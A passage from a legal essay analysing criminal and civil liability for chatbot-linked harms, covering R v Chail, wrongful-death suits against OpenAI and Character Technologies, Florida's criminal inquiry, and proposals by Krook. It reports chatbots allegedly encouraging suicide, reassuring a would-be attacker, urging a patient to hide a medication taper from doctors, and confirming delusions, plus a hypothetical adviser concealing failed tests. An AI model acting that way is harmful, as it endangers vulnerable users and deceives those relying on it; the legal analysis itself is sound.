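Commentators on AI and crime often cite the case of Chail, who had been talking to a chatbot. The sentencing judge in *R v Chail*, Hilliard (2023), set out the events. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. That spring he applied for several military and police jobs, some of them to get close to the royal family. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas", and on 9 November he bought the crossbow. He joined Replika, an app for creating artificial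 companions, on 2 December.

Chail's companion, which he called Sarai, sent messages that both encouraged and discouraged him. When he asked on 22 December whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him that this would be all right. On 11 December, when he said he would probably die, it had replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. He told the police he gave himself up because he remembered those words, and Hilliard accepted this.

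Help Net Security says the judge accepted that the chatbot's encouragement influenced a vulnerable defendant. In the sentencing remarks, that view appears in psychiatrists' evidence. One thought Chail would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement he seemed to have received. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought the chatbot's supportive programming might have strengthened his intentions.

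Hilliard accepted that by Christmas Chail was psychotic and believed he was communicating with an angel through the app. But he found that Chail still bore "significant" responsibility, because the idea of killing the Queen came before the psychosis, which began in September at the earliest. The sentence was nine years in custody and a further five on licence, according to the legal blog obiterj (2023).

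Suppose a human friend had sent Sarai's reassuring messages, hoping that Chail would kill the Queen. The friend could be guilty of encouraging a crime, but Chail would not be her instrument, because he knew whom he meant to kill and had bought the weapon before he met her. His illness would probably not change this, since the friend would only have approved of a plan that Chail had made himself. By contrast, the German psychiatrist prepared almost everything for his patient's suicide, and H and P invented the Cat King.

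The dates are the best evidence for this conclusion, because the date Chail bought the crossbow does not depend on what he later said about himself. His case would be much harder if the chatbot had first persuaded him that the Queen was a danger to mankind.

### What developers have to know

Nobody prosecuted Replika's developer as the perpetrator behind Chail, and it is hard to see what the charge would have been. Developers rarely know that a particular user exists, so prosecutors would normally have to show that a company knew its product was dangerous and disregarded the danger.

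Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for American lawyers, compares earlier cases about dangerous products and animals. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire involving a Pinto's fuel tank. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about the defect and chose to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver and found no basis for charging the company operating the car.

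Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour in San Francisco after about 30 incidents in which they were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. People had repeatedly warned her, and she knew she was not strong enough to hold the dogs. A jury convicted her of murder, but the trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge. The case reached the California Supreme Court, which held that this kind of murder requires the defendant to know that her conduct endangers another person's life.

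Knoller was responsible because she took animals she knew to be dangerous among people who could not avoid them, so there was no need to call the dogs innocent agents. A prosecutor could make a similar argument against a developer that had repeatedly seen its system give lethal advice in tests and released it unchanged. Ford's acquittal suggests juries may be reluctant to convict a company on such evidence.

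Convicting a developer as an accessory to a user's crime is harder, because prosecutors must generally prove that the developer wanted the crime to succeed. Just Security contrasts two cases. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and taught advertisers how to get past moderation. Several of its officers pleaded guilty or were convicted. FedEx delivered drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite official warnings, but it treated them like other customers, and the government dropped the case during the trial. A developer whose general-purpose chatbot answers criminals the same way as everyone else is more like FedEx.

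A deployer may know much more than the developer. The factory owner's adviser earns points when technicians open a dangerous valve. If the owner knows that the valve will injure somebody and uses the adviser to conceal this, he is in Catherine Michael's position, and the technician is his innocent agent. If he knows only that the adviser leaves out failed tests, he may be reckless or grossly negligent. If an outside company designed the scoring and he had no reason to question it, a prosecutor would have to look to that company instead.

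### Lawsuits over deaths

Families who sue developers do not have to prove a crime. They usually claim that the chatbot was a defective product or that the company was negligent, and these claims can succeed even if nobody at the company wanted anyone to die.

In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming dependent on a companion chatbot. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what caused the death.

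In *Raine v OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, 16, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reports their allegation that Adam killed himself after ChatGPT encouraged him. Their claims include product liability and negligence. OpenAI has denied responsibility and argued that Adam misused the service.

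Many similar suits followed. On 1 December 2026, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

One of them is the family of Mathias Habib, 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, announced their suit on 16 October. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), the claims in this suit and two others filed with it include product liability, negligence, manslaughter and deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide. The last two are crimes, but a private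 claimant cannot prosecute OpenAI, so the lawyers are presumably using them to show that the company broke a legal duty.

If the allegation is true, Habib was misled about the reasons for dying, not about whether he would die. Under the distinction from the Sirius case, deception about reasons is the weaker ground for calling him an instrument. His age might matter more under the German conditions for a free decision, and in America his family could cite *Commonwealth v Carter*.

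The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026 for negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. They allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping her seizure medication in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February, about two days after her last dose.

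Wan was not trying to die. If the chatbot persuaded her that the schedule was safe, she was mistaken about the danger of her own act, as Ruth was when she relied on Owen's four studies. A human adviser who knew the danger and intended her death could have used that act to kill her. But Wan also knew that something might be wrong. She expressed concern at least 158 times, according to a *New York Times* count reported by City News Service. A defence lawyer could argue that those messages prove she understood the risk. Her parents' lawyers could reply that she kept asking because she did not know, and that some of the answers reassured her.

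Her parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm safeguard and should have built one for prescriptions. They do not claim that the company wanted to harm her. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they base their argument on OpenAI's published rules for its models. Under those rules, users cannot override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the model she used is no longer available. No court had ruled on the allegations when City News Service reported them.

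In 2025, a Connecticut man killed his mother and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusions about her. If his illness made him incapable of guilt, he could have been somebody's innocent agent, but only if that person knew about the delusions and used them to have her killed. The estate instead alleges that a product made the delusions worse.

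No court appears to have treated a user in any of these cases as an instrument of a chatbot or its developer, but the idea may still matter indirectly. American courts have often treated suicide as an intervening act that relieves a negligent defendant of liability, so a company can argue that the user's own decision caused the death. The family must then show that the decision was not free, or that the company should have guarded against it.

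### The Florida inquiry

On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's answers to Phoenix Ikner, a student accused of killing two people and wounding several others at Florida State University in April 2025. Ikner had pleaded not guilty. CBS News' *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI* reports that his chat logs included questions about ammunition and the busiest time at the student union. Uthmeier said his prosecutors would charge a person with murder if that person had given the same answers. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers from public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity.

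The legal theory behind the remark is accomplice liability, although the remark sounds like innocent agency. Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026) explains that Florida treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal. A person who knowingly helped a murderer could therefore face a murder charge even though the murderer understood what he was doing. If Ikner did what the prosecution alleges, nothing in the reported messages suggests that ChatGPT deceived him about it.

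The comparison with a person also leaves out the hardest part of the case, which is proving knowledge and intent. If a shop assistant tells a stranger when the student union is busiest and he later attacks it, she is guilty of murder only if she realised what he was planning and meant to help. The chatbot's answers alone cannot prove that OpenAI had that state of mind. Prosecutors would need evidence of what people at the company knew, which may be why the state demanded its training materials and its policies on users' threats.

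Florida also sued OpenAI on 1 June, after widening its inquiry to consider possible criminal charges (WFSU News, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026). On 28 September, Attorney General Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company developing new models until it had additional safety measures in place (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). Earlier that month, he had proposed a law creating criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026). He would have less need for this law if he were confident that the existing law on accessories covered such companies.

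### Proposals to fill the gap

Krook rejects punishing AI systems themselves. A court could ban one copy of an agent, but its user could start another within minutes. Banning the whole model would affect every other user. He would instead extend the liability of the people and companies around the system.

He proposes strict liability offences, which require no proof of intent or carelessness, for developers whose systems create serious risks to society. He also recommends "systems intentionality", an Australian approach that infers a company's state of mind from the systems it operates. Like Mukherjee and Chang's approach, this would let a court judge the factory by how it designed its adviser's scoring, without having to find one manager who understood all of it.

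Systems intentionality is the better proposal because it still requires some fault. Krook admits that people continue to find ways round safeguards after years of research, so under strict liability a developer could take every known precaution and still be a criminal. Coco considers strict liability for especially hazardous uses of AI in war, and says it would depart significantly from the principles of international criminal law. The objection to strict liability is much weaker if the company only has to pay compensation, because it profits from the system and can insure against the losses.

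Krook would make it an offence for users to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, though he recognises that this could catch researchers looking for weaknesses. He also suggests borrowing from England's Animals Act 1971, so that a person who knowingly releases a dangerous agent answers for what it does. But that Act makes an animal's keeper pay for the damage it causes, without making him criminally liable for it. If someone asks an agent to make money and it sets up a pyramid scheme, it might be reasonable to make him repay the victims, but it is much harder to justify convicting him of a fraud that he neither wanted nor could have predicted.

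Krook's least convincing proposal is strict liability for hired workers. He limits it to risks that are common knowledge, but a court would then have to ask what an ordinary worker ought to have known, which is very close to asking whether she was negligent. A duty of reasonable care would be clearer. If an AI agent asks a worker to receive a huge sum of money and pass it on, she should ask where the money came from, but someone who delivers an ordinary parcel cannot investigate every customer.

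Strict liability would also fall on the person who knew least. An agent that divides a plan into harmless errands keeps each worker ignorant of the plan, and a worker who took more care would seldom discover it. Krook himself warns that when investigators cannot find the user, the worker may be the only person they can identify, and they may have a strong incentive to hold her responsible. If the law required no proof of knowledge or carelessness, the nurse whom Catherine Michael deceived would be convicted if nobody could find Michael.
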